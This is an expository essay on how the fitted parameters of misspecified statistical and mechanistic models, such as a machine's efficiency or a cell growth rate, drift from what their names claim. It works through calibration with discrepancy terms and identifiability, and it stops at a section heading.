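# How fitted parameters lose the meaning of their names when a structured model is wrong

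## What a parameter's name claims and what fitting delivers

A structured model takes its form from theory or design before anyone fits it to data, so its parts stand for things in the world. An equation for a colony of cells contains a growth rate. An image classifier may compute a score for wing colour before naming a bird. A model of a person's choices contains a reward function, which gives each outcome or action a number for how good it is. Researchers fit such models by adjusting the free quantities, called parameters, until the output matches the observations as closely as possible. They then often report the fitted numbers as findings about the cells or the person.

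Such a finding depends on the rest of the model. If the equation lacks a process that affects the data, the fitting procedure can account for it only by shifting the parameters the equation does have, and it will do so because that improves the fit. This compensating shift is called absorption. The curve can then follow the data closely even though the number labelled "growth rate" differs from the rate at which the cells grow.

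### Physical and tuning parameters

Some parameters can absorb a model's error without harm. *Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2014) separates tuning parameters from physical parameters. People adjust tuning parameters to make the model fit reality better and have little interest in their true values. They do want to know the true value of a physical parameter, often so they can use it in conditions where they have no data. The same distinction applies outside physics. A named parameter is a fitted quantity whose name implies that it measures something outside the model, such as a heating rate or a person's preference.

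When a model is wrong, it is harder to say what the true value of a named parameter is. In one of O'Hagan's examples, an object in a hot medium warms up, then cools as the medium cools. The model gives its temperature at time t as θ₁ · t · exp(−θ₂t), where θ₁ is the initial heating rate and θ₂ controls the cooling. O'Hagan lets the real temperature follow a different curve, 10t · (1 + t²/10)^(−1.5), in which neither parameter appears. The heating rate still has a true value, since any smooth curve has a slope at time zero, and here that slope is 10. The true value of the cooling parameter is harder to define because the real cooling is not exponential. O'Hagan has to choose a definition, and the chosen one, based on the logarithm of the curve at its point of inflection, gives 0.413. Part of the problem with named parameters therefore exists before any fitting, because some names identify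 a true value less clearly than others.

### Misspecification and identifiability

A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the process that generated the data. Misspecification can be partial. Shalizi points out in *How to Tell That Your Model Is Wrong; and, What Happens Afterwards* that a family of models may match one aspect of the data, such as the average outcome under each condition, but get the full distribution wrong.

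A parameter is identifiable when different values of it predict different data. It lacks structural identifiability when even unlimited, noise-free observations of the kind available could not determine its value. For example, if a machine's output equals its efficiency times the quality of its fuel times the quantity burned, records of output and quantity determine the product of efficiency and fuel quality, but not either one separately. A parameter lacks practical identifiability when the data at hand are too few, too noisy or too poorly placed to narrow down its value, though better data would.

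The two failures are independent. The machine's efficiency is unidentifiable even if its equation is correct. A straight line fitted to a curved relation is the wrong model, but exactly one slope fits best, and a moderate amount of data is enough to estimate it precisely. A narrow interval around an estimate is therefore evidence that the parameter is identifiable, but not that the model is right. Attempts to fix one failure can also cause the other. Browning, Flegg and Murphy (2025), in *A cautionary tale of model misspecification and identifiability*, warn that biologists who simplify a model to make its parameters identifiable may get precise estimates of the wrong values. Making a model more flexible risks equifinality, in which several parameter settings fit the data equally well.

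### Where the estimate goes when the model is wrong

The usual way to fit a statistical model is maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameter value that makes the observed data most probable. If the model is correct, the estimate approaches the true value as data accumulate. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, asked whether the estimate still approaches a limit when the model is wrong, and whether that limit has any meaning. White credits Berk, in a Bayesian setting, and Huber, in a classical one, with independently raising the question earlier.

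The estimate does approach a definite limit, under fairly general conditions, and the argument is short. Stanford University's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a set of lecture notes, gives it in outline. Let g be the true distribution of the data and f(x|θ) the model's distribution when its parameter equals θ. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth to the model is

D(θ) = average of [log g(X) − log f(X|θ)], with X drawn from g.

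The divergence D(θ) is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Maximum likelihood picks the θ with the highest average of log f(X|θ) over the sample. As the sample grows, that average approaches the average under g, which equals the average of log g(X) minus D(θ). Since log g(X) does not involve θ, maximising the likelihood is equivalent, in the limit, to minimising the divergence. The θ that minimises it is called the pseudo-true value, and it is the value a fitted parameter approaches with unlimited data when the model is misspecified. For a model with normally distributed errors of constant size, the divergence is proportional to the average squared gap between the true mean and the model's mean, so the pseudo-true value is the least-squares fit.

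A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior distribution over parameter values and updates it on the data. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves that the updated distribution concentrates near the values that minimise the same divergence among those the prior allows.

This is why more data cannot help. The estimate scatters around the pseudo-true value with a spread proportional to one over the square root of the sample size, so four times the data halves the width of the confidence interval. The centre of the interval converges on the pseudo-true value. If that value differs from the quantity the parameter is named after, even a high-confidence interval will exclude the quantity's true value once the sample is large enough.

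The interval's width may also be wrong. The textbook formula for it relies on an equality between two measures of how much information the data carry, which generally fails when the model is wrong. White's test for misspecification checks for this failure. According to *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020), a Bayesian interval can then cover its target at a rate arbitrarily far from its stated rate. White's "sandwich" formula estimates the two measures separately, which corrects the width but doesn't move the centre.

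### A worked example

Suppose each unit of fertiliser adds 2 units to a crop's yield and irrigation adds b units, so a field given a units of fertiliser yields y = 2a + b. Farmers who buy more fertiliser also tend to irrigate more, and in the fields on record b averages 0.8a. An analyst who has no record of irrigation fits y = c · a by least squares.

The best c equals the average of a · y divided by the average of a². Putting 2a + b in place of y gives

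c = 2 + (average of a · b) / (average of a²) = 2 + 0.8 = 2.8.

The coefficient of 2.8 also reflects the effect of irrigation. If the analyst reports it as "the effect of a unit of fertiliser", the figure is off by 40%. Data from ten thousand more fields of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

The fit may also look faultless. If b scatters around 0.8a in a normal distribution of constant width, then y = 2.8a plus noise describes the recorded pairs of a and y exactly, and the divergence at 2.8 is zero. The model is misspecified only as a description of the process, which includes how yield responds when someone changes the fertiliser but not the irrigation. Data on a and y from these fields cannot reveal this error. Detecting it would require a record of b, or fields in which a and b vary differently.

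The limit of 2.8 depends on both the fields and the fitting method. If a drought cuts irrigation until b averages 0.3a, the same regression approaches 2.3. If an agronomist assigns fertiliser to fields at random, irrigation is no longer correlated with it, and a regression with a constant term to absorb the average of b approaches 2. The limit also depends on the loss, which is the penalty that the fit minimises. Suppose the ratio b/a varies independently of a, with a mean of 0.8 and a median of 0.5 because a few farmers irrigate very heavily. Minimising squared errors then gives 2.8, while minimising absolute errors gives 2.5. In a correct model with symmetric noise, both methods would approach the same number.

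### Why the design matters

Design is the choice of where, when and under what conditions to collect data. It affects the fitted parameter values of a wrong model because the divergence is an average over the conditions in the data, and the model's errors differ between conditions. Reducing the error under one condition can increase it under another, and fitting gives more weight to conditions with more observations. In a correct model, the same parameter value is best under every condition, so the design affects only the precision of the estimate.

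O'Hagan's example of a heated object shows how large the effect can be. He fitted the wrong model to 91 observations from each of three time ranges. The figures in brackets are standard deviations.

| Times observed | Initial heating rate θ₁ | Cooling parameter θ₂ | Time of highest temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 | 10.57 (0.11) | 0.159 (0.049) | 5.00 (0.47) |
| 0.2 to 2 | 11.11 (0.13) | 0.237 (0.023) | 3.61 (0.13) |
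| 0.4 to 4 | 12.77 (0.19) | 0.401 (0.033) | 2.52 (0.04) |
| True value | 10 | 0.413 | 2.24 |

Early measurements give the closest estimate of the heating rate, but it is still about five standard deviations from the true value. Their estimate of the cooling parameter is poor because they contain little trace of cooling, and the fitted peak comes at more than twice its real time. The longest range gives an almost exact estimate of the cooling parameter but the worst estimate of the heating rate. None of the three designs recovers both. A reader who saw only the estimates from the longest range could not tell which of the two to trust.

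Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) explain in *Models as Approximations I* that two teams may use the same variables and the same linear model and still estimate different quantities, because the true relation is curved and their observations fall on different parts of the curve. In reviews that pool many studies, this discrepancy looks like a real difference between populations. The model's error is hard to detect when a study covers a narrow range of conditions, since almost any curve looks straight over a short stretch.

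### Interpretational confounding

Social scientists described the gap between a variable's name and its fitted meaning half a century ago. They often work with latent variables, quantities such as ambition or social status that a model infers from indicators because nobody observes them directly. Burt (1976), in *Interpretational Confounding of Unobserved Variables in Structural Equation Models*, used "interpretational confounding" to describe what happens when such a variable acquires an empirical meaning other than the one assigned to it beforehand. *The Fallacy of the Theoretical Meaning of Formative Constructs* (Guyon, 2018) distinguishes the nominal meaning, which is the researcher's initial interpretation, from the empirical meaning, which emerges after the researcher has fitted the measurement model.

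Researchers later disagreed about the cause. Some latent variables have effect indicators, which the variable influences, as anxiety influences answers on a questionnaire. Others have causal indicators, which influence the variable, as income and schooling contribute to socio-economic status. The weights on causal indicators depend partly on the outcomes the variable is used to explain, so "status" in a study of health may be a different mixture of income and schooling from "status" in a study of voting. Howell, Breivik and Wilcox argued in 2007 that causal indicators are inherently prone to this drift in meaning. Bollen (2007), in *Interpretational Confounding Is Due to Misspecification, Not to Type of Indicator*, replied that the drift occurs when a model is structurally wrong and has too little identification to reveal the error, and that it does not occur with either kind of indicator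 when the model is correctly specified.

*Calling models with causal indicators "measurement models" implies more than they can deliver* argues, against Bollen, that causal indicators constrain a latent variable too loosely to single it out, and that measurement requires effect indicators. Bollen's diagnosis seems more useful beyond psychology, because it applies to any named parameter and explains why the error goes unnoticed. But his opponents' point still holds within his account, because "correctly specified" is a demanding condition and misspecification is hard to detect in a loosely constrained model.

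*A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor* observes that a questionnaire can pass every usual check that its items reflect a single factor, and it may still be unclear whether the factor itself affects later outcomes or the separate items do. The paper finds that researchers commonly assume the factor itself has the effect, although this assumption has implications they could test.

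### The defence of models as approximations

A serious reply is that if every model is an approximation, a pseudo-true value is the best approximation of its kind and a well-defined fact about the data. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2016) build a theory of regression on this idea in *Models as Approximations II*. They treat a parameter as a rule that assigns a number to any distribution of data, whether or not the model holds. On their view, the slopes 2 and 2.8 are answers to different questions, one with irrigation in the regression and one without. For associations in observational data, they say, there is no "omitted variables bias", only regressions with more or fewer variables. They also separate defining a quantity from deciding whether it means anything in a given case.

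In these fields, yield is indeed higher by 2.8 units, on average, for each extra unit of fertiliser. The number is useful for predicting yield in other fields from the same population, and the analyst can use the sandwich formula to give it a valid margin of error. That margin can be much wider than the usual one. In a regression of homelessness on the features of 505 Los Angeles census tracts, Buja and colleagues found that the sandwich formula raised the standard error for industrial land use from 0.321 to 0.592, enough to make an apparently clear association doubtful.

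This defence does not justify the parameter's name. A farmer who adds a unit of fertiliser and no water will gain 2 units, whatever the best linear approximation is. Buja and colleagues limit their claim about omitted variables to association "as opposed to causal" questions, so they do not dispute this. The defence also does not justify using 2.8 in a region where farmers irrigate differently.

Their theory supplies a partial check. They call a fitted quantity well-specified if it stays the same however the observations are distributed across the possible conditions, and they test this by giving extra weight to different parts of the data in turn. In the Los Angeles data, the coefficient for the share of minority residents was negative where that share was low and positive where it was high, so the single overall figure described neither kind of tract. But the fertiliser coefficient would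 pass, because average yield is 2.8a at every level of a and reweighting by a doesn't change the slope. The check therefore detects curvature but can miss an omitted variable that varies with a.

Critics of robust standard errors go further. *On the So-Called "Huber Sandwich Estimator" and "Robust Standard Errors"* (2009) argues that under serious misspecification the estimated parameters are probably meaningless, "except perhaps as descriptive statistics". King and Roberts (2015), in *How Robust Standard Errors Expose Methodological Problems They Do Not Fix*, add that when robust and ordinary standard errors diverge, it takes considerable optimism to assume that the rest of the model is sound. Both camps still accept the fitted number as a description. That is enough for a tuning parameter, but for a named parameter someone still has to show that the pseudo-true value matches the quantity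 it is named for.

A fitted parameter sometimes keeps its meaning even when the model is wrong. White showed that the limit of an estimate may or may not be right for a particular parameter of interest. The slopes of a linear regression, for example, keep their meaning as long as the average outcome really is linear, even if the model is wrong about the noise. *On the role of parametrization in models with a misspecified nuisance component* (2024) looks for more general conditions under which an estimate stays correct despite arbitrary errors in the parts of a model that are not of interest. Whether it does depends on how the analyst divides the model into parameters, and in some problems, including certain comparisons of matched pairs, the analyst can check the conditions without knowing the true model.

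## The efficiency of a machine: modelling the error of the model

If an omission distorts a model's parameters, one remedy is to add a discrepancy term, an extra function that represents the difference between the model and reality, and estimate it together with the parameters. Statisticians who fit computer simulations to measurements have done this since 2001. *Learning about physical parameters* (Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan, 2014) examines this remedy using a one-parameter model of a "simple machine", which is small enough to work through by hand. The remedy improves the predictions much more than the parameter estimate.

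### A machine with friction

The machine turns an amount of effort x into an amount of work. An ideal machine would produce y = bx, where b is its efficiency, the rate at which it converts effort into work. The real machine loses some work to friction, and its output is

ζ(x) = 0.65x / (1 + x/20).

At very low effort the denominator is close to 1, so each unit of effort yields about 0.65 units of work. The efficiency therefore has a true value of 0.65, the slope of the real curve at zero effort. The work per unit of effort falls as effort increases, to 0.59 at x = 2, 0.54 at x = 4 and 0.50 at x = 6.

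Suppose an analyst fits y = bx by least squares to observations spread evenly over some range of efforts. With unlimited data, the best b minimises the integral of (ζ(x) − bx)² over that range. The derivative with respect to b is zero when the integral of x(ζ(x) − bx) is zero, which gives

b* = ∫ xζ(x) dx / ∫ x² dx.

This is the pseudo-true value of the efficiency for that range. The integral in the numerator has a closed form, since xζ(x) = 13x²/(20 + x) has the antiderivative 13[x²/2 − 20x + 400 ln(20 + x)]. For efforts between 0.1 and 2, the two integrals are 1.613 and 2.666, and their ratio is 0.605. Between 0.1 and 4, they are 12.07 and 21.33, with a ratio of 0.566. Between 2 and 6, they are 36.68 and 69.33, with a ratio of 0.529. O'Hagan reports limits of 0.605, 0.565 and 0.529, which match these ratios except that the second is lower by 0.001.

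The formula also shows why every limit is too low. Since ζ(x) is x times the work per unit of effort, b* is the average work per unit of effort, weighted by x². Every value in that average is below 0.65, and the weights favour high efforts, where friction lowers the value most.

O'Hagan fitted the line to samples of three sizes. The figures in brackets are standard deviations.

| Observations | Efforts 0.1 to 2 | Efforts 0.1 to 4 | Efforts 2 to 6 |
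|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

As the sample grows from 11 to 91 observations, the standard deviations fall by roughly two thirds. For efforts between 2 and 6, the true efficiency is 5 standard deviations from the estimate with 11 observations and 17 with 91. The estimate closest to the truth, 0.656, is that close only because noise pushed it above its limit of 0.605. With 91 observations, the estimate is 0.611. The lowest range has the least bias but also the least precision, because small efforts produce little work to measure.

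The model's error would be hard to see in a plot of the data. For efforts between 0.1 and 4, the best line stays within about 0.1 of the real curve, while the work rises to 2.17. O'Hagan says that it takes a lot of data to see any curvature even in this model, and that it is harder still to see what is going wrong in more complex models.

In a model with two parameters, both can absorb part of the model's error, and a quantity computed from them may still be nearly right. For the heated object of the previous section, the fit with the least accurate heating rate gave a highest temperature of 11.85, close to the true 12.17, while the fit with the most accurate heating rate gave 19.42.

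### Adding a discrepancy term

Before 2001, analysts usually adjusted a simulation's parameters until it fitted the data, then made predictions as if the fitted values were correct. Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed a method that also allows for the error that remains even at the best-fitting values. They tried it on data from a release of radiation at Tomsk. Applied to the machine, the method has four steps.

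1. Write each observation as the model's output plus a discrepancy plus measurement noise: zᵢ = bxᵢ + δ(xᵢ) + εᵢ. The general version also multiplies the model's output by an unknown scale factor.
2. Choose a prior distribution for b and another for the unknown function δ.
3. Update both on the data at once, which gives a joint posterior distribution for the efficiency and the discrepancy.
4. Predict the work at a new effort by adding the estimated discrepancy to bx.

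The second step needs a probability distribution over functions, and Kennedy and O'Hagan use a Gaussian process. Under a Gaussian process, the function's values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution, so a mean for each input and a covariance for each pair of inputs specify the whole process. A common choice is a mean of zero and a covariance of σ² exp(−φ(s − t)²) between inputs s and t, where σ sets the typical size of the discrepancy and φ sets how quickly it can change. This covariance makes values at neighbouring inputs strongly correlated, so smooth functions are more probable. By setting the mean to zero, the analyst assumes neither that the model is too high nor that it is too low.

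Ordinary least squares treats the gaps between the line and the data as independent errors. With a discrepancy term in the model, a line that is too high at x = 3 is probably too high at x = 3.1 as well, so many observations close together add little information about the slope. The interval for b therefore widens to reflect the possibility that the model is wrong.

If the model is a slow simulation, Kennedy and O'Hagan also replace it with an emulator, a fast statistical approximation trained on a limited number of runs. Spitieris and Steinsland (2022), in *Learning Physics between Digital Twins with Low-Fidelity Models and Physics-Informed Gaussian Processes*, report that the computation grows as the cube of the number of runs and observations combined.

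For the simple machine, O'Hagan reports that the posterior distribution for b is much broader than before and does not get worse with more data, but still misses the true value. Prediction improves a great deal. With observations between 0 and 4, the predicted work at x = 1.5 is accurate and becomes more accurate with more data. The prediction at x = 6 is still acceptable, but extra data between 0 and 4 don't improve it, and predictions get worse at higher efforts.

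### Why any efficiency fits

The first step causes this because, for any value of b, the discrepancy δ(x) = ζ(x) − bx makes the sum bx + δ(x) equal to reality, ζ(x). The table shows this for three values of b at two efforts.

| Efficiency b | Discrepancy at x = 1 | Discrepancy at x = 4 | Sum at x = 1 | Sum at x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | +0.319 | +0.967 | 0.619 | 2.167 |
| 0.65 | −0.031 | −0.433 | 0.619 | 2.167 |
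| 1.00 | −0.381 | −1.833 | 0.619 | 2.167 |

Unlimited observations would determine the sum bx + δ(x) exactly within their range, which is all that interpolation requires, but not how to divide it between the two terms. The efficiency was identifiable in the wrong model, but its estimate converged on the wrong number. Adding the discrepancy removes that false certainty and makes the efficiency unidentifiable.

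The posterior distribution still gives some values of b more probability than others because of the priors. At b = 0.65, the discrepancy needed is −0.65x²/(20 + x), which is negative at every effort and reaches −0.433 at x = 4. At b = 0.566, the discrepancy stays between about +0.06 and −0.10 and changes sign. A zero-mean prior gives the second function a higher probability, so it pulls the estimate towards the least-squares answer. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) warns that the discrepancy's prior can continue to shape the parameter estimates however much data analysts collect. *Elastic Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Model Calibration* (2026) concludes that an analyst must constrain at least one of the discrepancy and the parameters well in advance, and preferably the parameters.

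Extrapolation fails for a related reason. Far from the data, a Gaussian process returns to its mean of zero, and the prediction becomes bx alone. At x = 20 the real machine produces 6.5 units of work, but the least-squares slope of 0.566 gives a prediction of 11.3, and the true efficiency gives 13. The true parameter gives the worse forecast because the least-squares slope partly accounts for friction. An analyst who wants to extrapolate needs to know both the efficiency and how friction behaves at high effort.

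Even so, researchers still widely consider the method a gold standard for prediction within the range of the data, according to the 2026 review. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (2017) proves, in a related setting, that the method's predictions converge on the real response.

### What prior knowledge adds

A zero-mean Gaussian process leaves out some of what an engineer knows about friction. Losses are zero at zero effort, negligible at very low effort, and grow as the effort rises. O'Hagan turned this knowledge into four conditions on the discrepancy, all of which the real discrepancy satisfies. Its value and slope are both zero at x = 0, and its slope is negative at x = 0.5 and at x = 1.5.

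The condition on the slope at zero matters most for the parameter b. The slope of the real curve at zero equals b plus the slope of the discrepancy there. If the discrepancy's slope is zero, b must equal the slope of the real curve at zero, which is how the example defines efficiency. Without this condition, the equations don't distinguish efficiency from any other slope.

A discrepancy of −cx², with c positive, meets all four conditions. Fitting bx − cx² to unlimited data between x = 0.1 and x = 4 gives a least-squares value of 0.642 for b, compared with 0.566 for the line alone. The remaining error of about 1% arises because real friction does not follow a square law exactly. The fitted curve also extrapolates well a short distance beyond the data, predicting 2.94 at x = 6, where the true value is 3.00. It fails farther out, and at x = 20 it predicts 2.7, less than half the true 6.5.

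O'Hagan similarly concludes that, in general, better knowledge of the discrepancy gives a better chance of finding the physical parameter, and that extrapolation requires better knowledge still. But people calibrate a model because they know too little about it. Nuclear TALENT's *Introduction to discrepancy models*, a text for physicists, says that it is often hard to state precisely where a theory holds. It proposes using qualitative statements, such as that the theory is more reliable in one regime than in another, to decide where the discrepancy may be large. For the machine, an engineer could allow a larger discrepancy at high effort without assuming a particular shape for the losses.

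### Defining the parameter by a distance

Some statisticians avoid the need for prior knowledge by changing what the parameter means. Tuo and Wu (2015), in *A theoretical framework for calibration in computer models*, argue that since the data cannot determine the true value, analysts should define the parameter as the value that brings the model closest to reality. They measure closeness by the L2 distance, the square root of the integral of the squared gap between model and reality. The resulting value is unique in most problems and minimises the average squared error of a prediction at a randomly chosen input. They acknowledge that a different measure of distance would give a different value.

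Tuo and Wu also show that Kennedy and O'Hagan's method converges to a different parameter value. In a simplified version, with noise-free data and a known covariance, the estimate minimises a norm that penalises oscillation heavily. Tuo and Wu illustrate this with three imaginary computer codes. The first code's error is a smooth curve with an L2 size of √20, about 4.5. The third code's error is the wave sin 2πx, which has an L2 size of 1 and is smaller than the first code's error at every input. On 11 evenly spaced points, the criterion that the method minimises is 12.6 for the first code and 17,979 for the third, so the method selects the first.

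Tuo and Wu call this a wrong choice, and it is wrong for anyone who will use the selected code on its own. But for someone who will add an estimated discrepancy to the code's output, a large, smooth error may be easier to correct than a small, rapidly varying one. The two criteria suit different uses of a model, and neither refers to the true value of a physical parameter.

For the simple machine, minimising the L2 distance between bx and ζ(x) is the calculation already done above, so the distance-based efficiency between 0.1 and 4 is 0.566, which is 13% too low. The new definition removes the ambiguity by defining the pseudo-true value as the correct one. *Efficient Calibration for Imperfect Computer Models* (2015) extends the approach to noisy data and finds that it needs fewer physical trials than ordinary least squares for the same precision. That is a real gain for prediction, but the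 efficiency estimated from those trials still approaches 0.566 rather than the machine's true efficiency.

Plumlee (2017), in *Bayesian Calibration of Inexact Computer Models*, keeps the Gaussian process but requires the discrepancy to be orthogonal to the model's sensitivity, the rate at which the output changes with the parameter. Two functions are orthogonal when the integral of their product is zero. This restriction prevents the discrepancy from having the same effect on the output as a change in the parameter, so the two can be separated using the data.

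For y = bx the sensitivity is x, so the restriction requires the integral of x(ζ(x) − bx) to be zero. The same equation gave the least-squares limit, so the orthogonal method also leads to 0.566. The real discrepancy at b = 0.65 violates the restriction because it is negative at every effort, so its product with x cannot integrate to zero. To the extent that friction resembles a lower efficiency, the method attributes its effect to b. The method can also be slow. *Bayesian Projected Calibration of Computer Models* (2018) reports that it took significantly longer to run than the alternatives tested, including a distance-based one that gave comparable results.

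### Other sources of information

Researchers have recently looked for facts that could constrain the discrepancy. In *Systematic structural discrepancy assessment for computer models*, Goldstein, Vernon and Cumming (2025) obtain some of these from the simulation. They separate internal discrepancy, which an analyst can measure by experimenting on the simulation, from external discrepancy, which cannot be measured this way. To measure the internal part, the analyst runs the simulation repeatedly at one setting while perturbing things it normally holds fixed. The analyst might let a constant drift over time, give the solver a finer grid, or add a little random noise at each step. The shift and spread of the outputs show how much those simplifications matter, and repeating the runs at other settings shows where they matter most.

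An analyst could let the machine's efficiency vary with effort and see how much the output changes. This would show that the assumption of constant efficiency matters more at high effort, but not which way the real efficiency changes. Estimating the external part of the model's error would still require judgement, and that part includes the effects of every process nobody thought to model.

Other methods add measurements. If one parameter affects several outputs, a wrong value may be hard to reconcile with all of them. *Posterior Geometry and Identifiability in Multi-Response Bayesian Calibration* (2026) notes that this reduces the confusion between parameters and discrepancy. It applies the method to lithium-ion batteries and distinguishes the parameters that the data constrain strongly from those they constrain weakly.

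Spitieris and Steinsland pooled data from several individuals. They simulated ten individuals, each with its own decay rate between 0.8 and 1.7, and fitted a model with the wrong starting height and no constant offset. Without a discrepancy term, the estimates were biased and overconfident. With a separate discrepancy for each individual, the 95% intervals covered the true rates but were too wide to guide decisions. When the individuals shared information through common prior distributions, the intervals became much narrower and still covered the true rates. Pooling works here because the individuals have related parameters and related errors. It would help less if an error shifted every individual's estimate in the same direction, because the pooled data would repeat that error.

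### Heart cells

The problem has practical consequences in models of heart cells. A heart cell's electrical pulse, the action potential, depends on currents through ion channels in its membrane. The equations for a channel include its rates of opening and closing, which researchers estimate from recorded currents. *Considering discrepancy when calibrating a mechanistic electrophysiology model* (Lei, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020) gives examples of the consequences of using a wrong model, both for a single channel and for the whole action potential.

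Lei and colleagues then calibrated an ion-channel model with two kinds of discrepancy term, a Gaussian process and an autoregressive-moving-average model. The latter relates the error at each moment to the errors and random shocks just before it. They found advantages and shortcomings in both and recommended neither as a general solution. *Calibration of ionic and cellular cardiac electrophysiology models*, a review of the field, identifies two obstacles: the discrepancy needs good priors, and there is no obvious way to forecast it in a new situation. The second is serious for a heart model calibrated under one pattern of stimulation and then used to predict the response to another.

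### Mirrors for chip-making

Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, quantified such a forecast for mirrors used in extreme ultraviolet lithography, a process for making computer chips. The mirrors reflect less light after heating. A simplified model of the damage has two named parameters: how strongly a barrier layer blocks diffusion, and how sensitive diffusion is to temperature. Neither is easy to measure directly. The data came from a Chinese lithography company, and Li and Xiong altered them for confidentiality.

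Five methods were fitted to samples heated to 400 degrees or less, then used to predict the reflectance of samples heated to between 400 and 500 degrees. An accurate 90% interval should contain about 90% of the observed values.

| Method | Typical prediction error | Observations inside the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy and O'Hagan | 0.0303 | 97.5% |
| Orthogonal discrepancy | 0.0232 | 60% |
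| Bayesian projected (distance-based) | 0.1132 | 0% |
| Li and Xiong, without residual term | 0.0276 | 100% |
| Li and Xiong, full method | 0.0109 | 100% |

Kennedy and O'Hagan's method left both parameters very uncertain, and its intervals covered nearly all the observations. The distance-based method gave narrow posterior distributions for the parameters, but none of its intervals contained the observed value, so a narrow posterior did not indicate a reliable forecast.

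Li and Xiong's method makes the parameters identifiable through another condition, that the discrepancy at the true parameter values averages to a stated constant, zero by default, over chosen regions. A residual term then lets the discrepancy depend nonlinearly on the parameters. For the simple machine between 0.1 and 4, the default condition gives an efficiency of 0.575, because friction doesn't average to zero. An engineer who knew the true average loss, about 0.155 units of work, could use it to set the constant and recover 0.65 exactly.

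Their simulations are weaker evidence than they appear that the full method needs no such knowledge. In the first simulation the true parameter is 2.5. The distance-based estimate has a mean squared error of 0.62 with 11 observations and 0.64 with 61, so more data do not improve it. The full method's error is about 0.0001 at both sizes. An analyst who knew the real discrepancy exactly and had to estimate only the parameter would have an error of 0.0026 with 11 observations, which is the noise variance of 0.01 divided by the sum of the squared inputs, 3.85. The full method's extra accuracy therefore cannot come from the observations and must come from its built-in assumptions. The true value suits those assumptions, because 2.5 is both the midpoint of the range the prior allows and the value around which the model's curved term is symmetric. The true value lies at the midpoint of the allowed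 range in all of their simulations.

The mirror data provide a fairer test because nobody set the answer in advance. Li and Xiong treat the accurate high-temperature forecasts as indirect evidence that the fitted parameters have physical meaning, and they acknowledge that the true values are unknown. In the simple machine, a biased efficiency gives better forecasts than the true one at an effort of 20, so accurate forecasts should still count only as indirect evidence.

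## The growth rate of cells: a precise estimate from a simplified model

Kennedy and O'Hagan's method adds a flexible function to a model's output. A flexible function can also replace the one term in an equation that is in doubt. Browning and colleagues tried this on models of growing cells, after showing that a standard growth equation can fit a growth curve well and still give a badly wrong growth rate. They simulated their data, so they knew the true rate in every case.

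### Two growth equations

Biologists often measure growth by placing cells in a dish at low density and watching until they fill it, which *The impact of experimental design choices on parameter inference* describes as a growth-to-confluence assay. The cells multiply quickly while they have room and slow down as they crowd together. A general equation for their density u is

du/dt = r · u · f(u/K).

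K is the carrying capacity, the highest density the dish can support. The crowding function f equals 1 in an empty dish and 0 at capacity. The named parameter is r, the growth rate per cell when the density is close to zero.

With û = u/K, the logistic model sets f(û) = 1 − û, so growth per cell falls in a straight line as the dish fills. Richards' model sets f(û) = 1 − û^β, where the exponent β controls how late crowding takes effect and β = 1 gives the logistic model. With β = 2, cells at half capacity still grow at 75% of the rate r, compared with 50% in the logistic model. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) points out that there is no reason to suppose a real process slows in a straight line.

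An analyst could therefore use Richards' model and estimate β along with r. The difficulty is visible in the solution of the equation, which *A closer look at parameter identifiability* (2023) gives in a form that, for β of 1 or more, amounts to

u(t) = K / [1 + ((K/u₀)^β − 1) · e^(−rβt)]^(1/β),

where u₀ is the starting density. Time appears only in the product rβt. Near capacity, the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to e^(−rβt), so late measurements determine the product of r and β. A population with r = 1 and β = 2 closes the gap at the same rate as one with r = 2 and β = 1. Only measurements at lower densities can tell them apart. *Parameter identifiability and model selection for sigmoid population growth models* found this problem in data on regrowing coral, which pinned down the parameters of the logistic model but not those of Richards' model.

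The value called the "growth rate" also depends on how the analyst writes the equation. *Mathematical modelling and uncertainty quantification for analysis of biphasic coral reef recovery* (2024) divides the rate by the exponent, a factor that most versions absorb into the rate. Under the paper's convention, the curve with r = 1 and β = 2 has a rate of 2.

*Think before you fit* (2025) lists two remedies for a poorly identifiable parameter: design a more informative experiment or simplify the model. Biologists often have their data before anyone analyses identifiability, so the remaining option is to simplify the model, here by fixing β at 1.

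### Identical cells with different growth rates

Browning and colleagues simulated cells with β = 2 and r = 1 per day, starting from five densities between 10% and 50% of capacity, and fitted the logistic model to each data set. The fits were excellent and every posterior distribution for r was narrow. But the plotted distributions lie between about 1.3 and 1.9, above the true value of 1, and shift with the starting density.

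Since 1 − û² = (1 − û)(1 + û), the logistic equation would reproduce the real growth exactly if its rate were r(1 + û). That rate is 1.1 at 10% of capacity, 1.5 at half capacity and 2 at capacity. The logistic model has a single rate for the whole curve, so the fitted rate is a compromise between these values. They are all above the true value of 1, and starting at a higher density removes the lowest of them.

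A least-squares logistic fit to noise-free curves sampled every half day for five days gives a rate of about 1.4 from a 10% start and 1.7 from a 50% start. The fitted curve for the 10% start differs from the real one by at most about 2% of capacity. The noise in the simulations has a standard deviation of the same size, which is why the misfit is so hard to see.

A biologist who compared two such experiments would find a statistically clear difference between identical cells. Starting densities do vary in practice. *Computationally efficient mechanism discovery for cell invasion with uncertainty quantification* analyses scratch assays in which researchers prepared prostate cancer cells at six densities, from 10,000 to 20,000 per well. A rate that changes with starting density in the same cells suggests that the model is wrong, so using several densities also helps to test the model. Browning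 and colleagues say that analysing the residuals or checking against unseen data can reveal the error too, but that it would probably go unnoticed with only one starting density.

### A flexible crowding function

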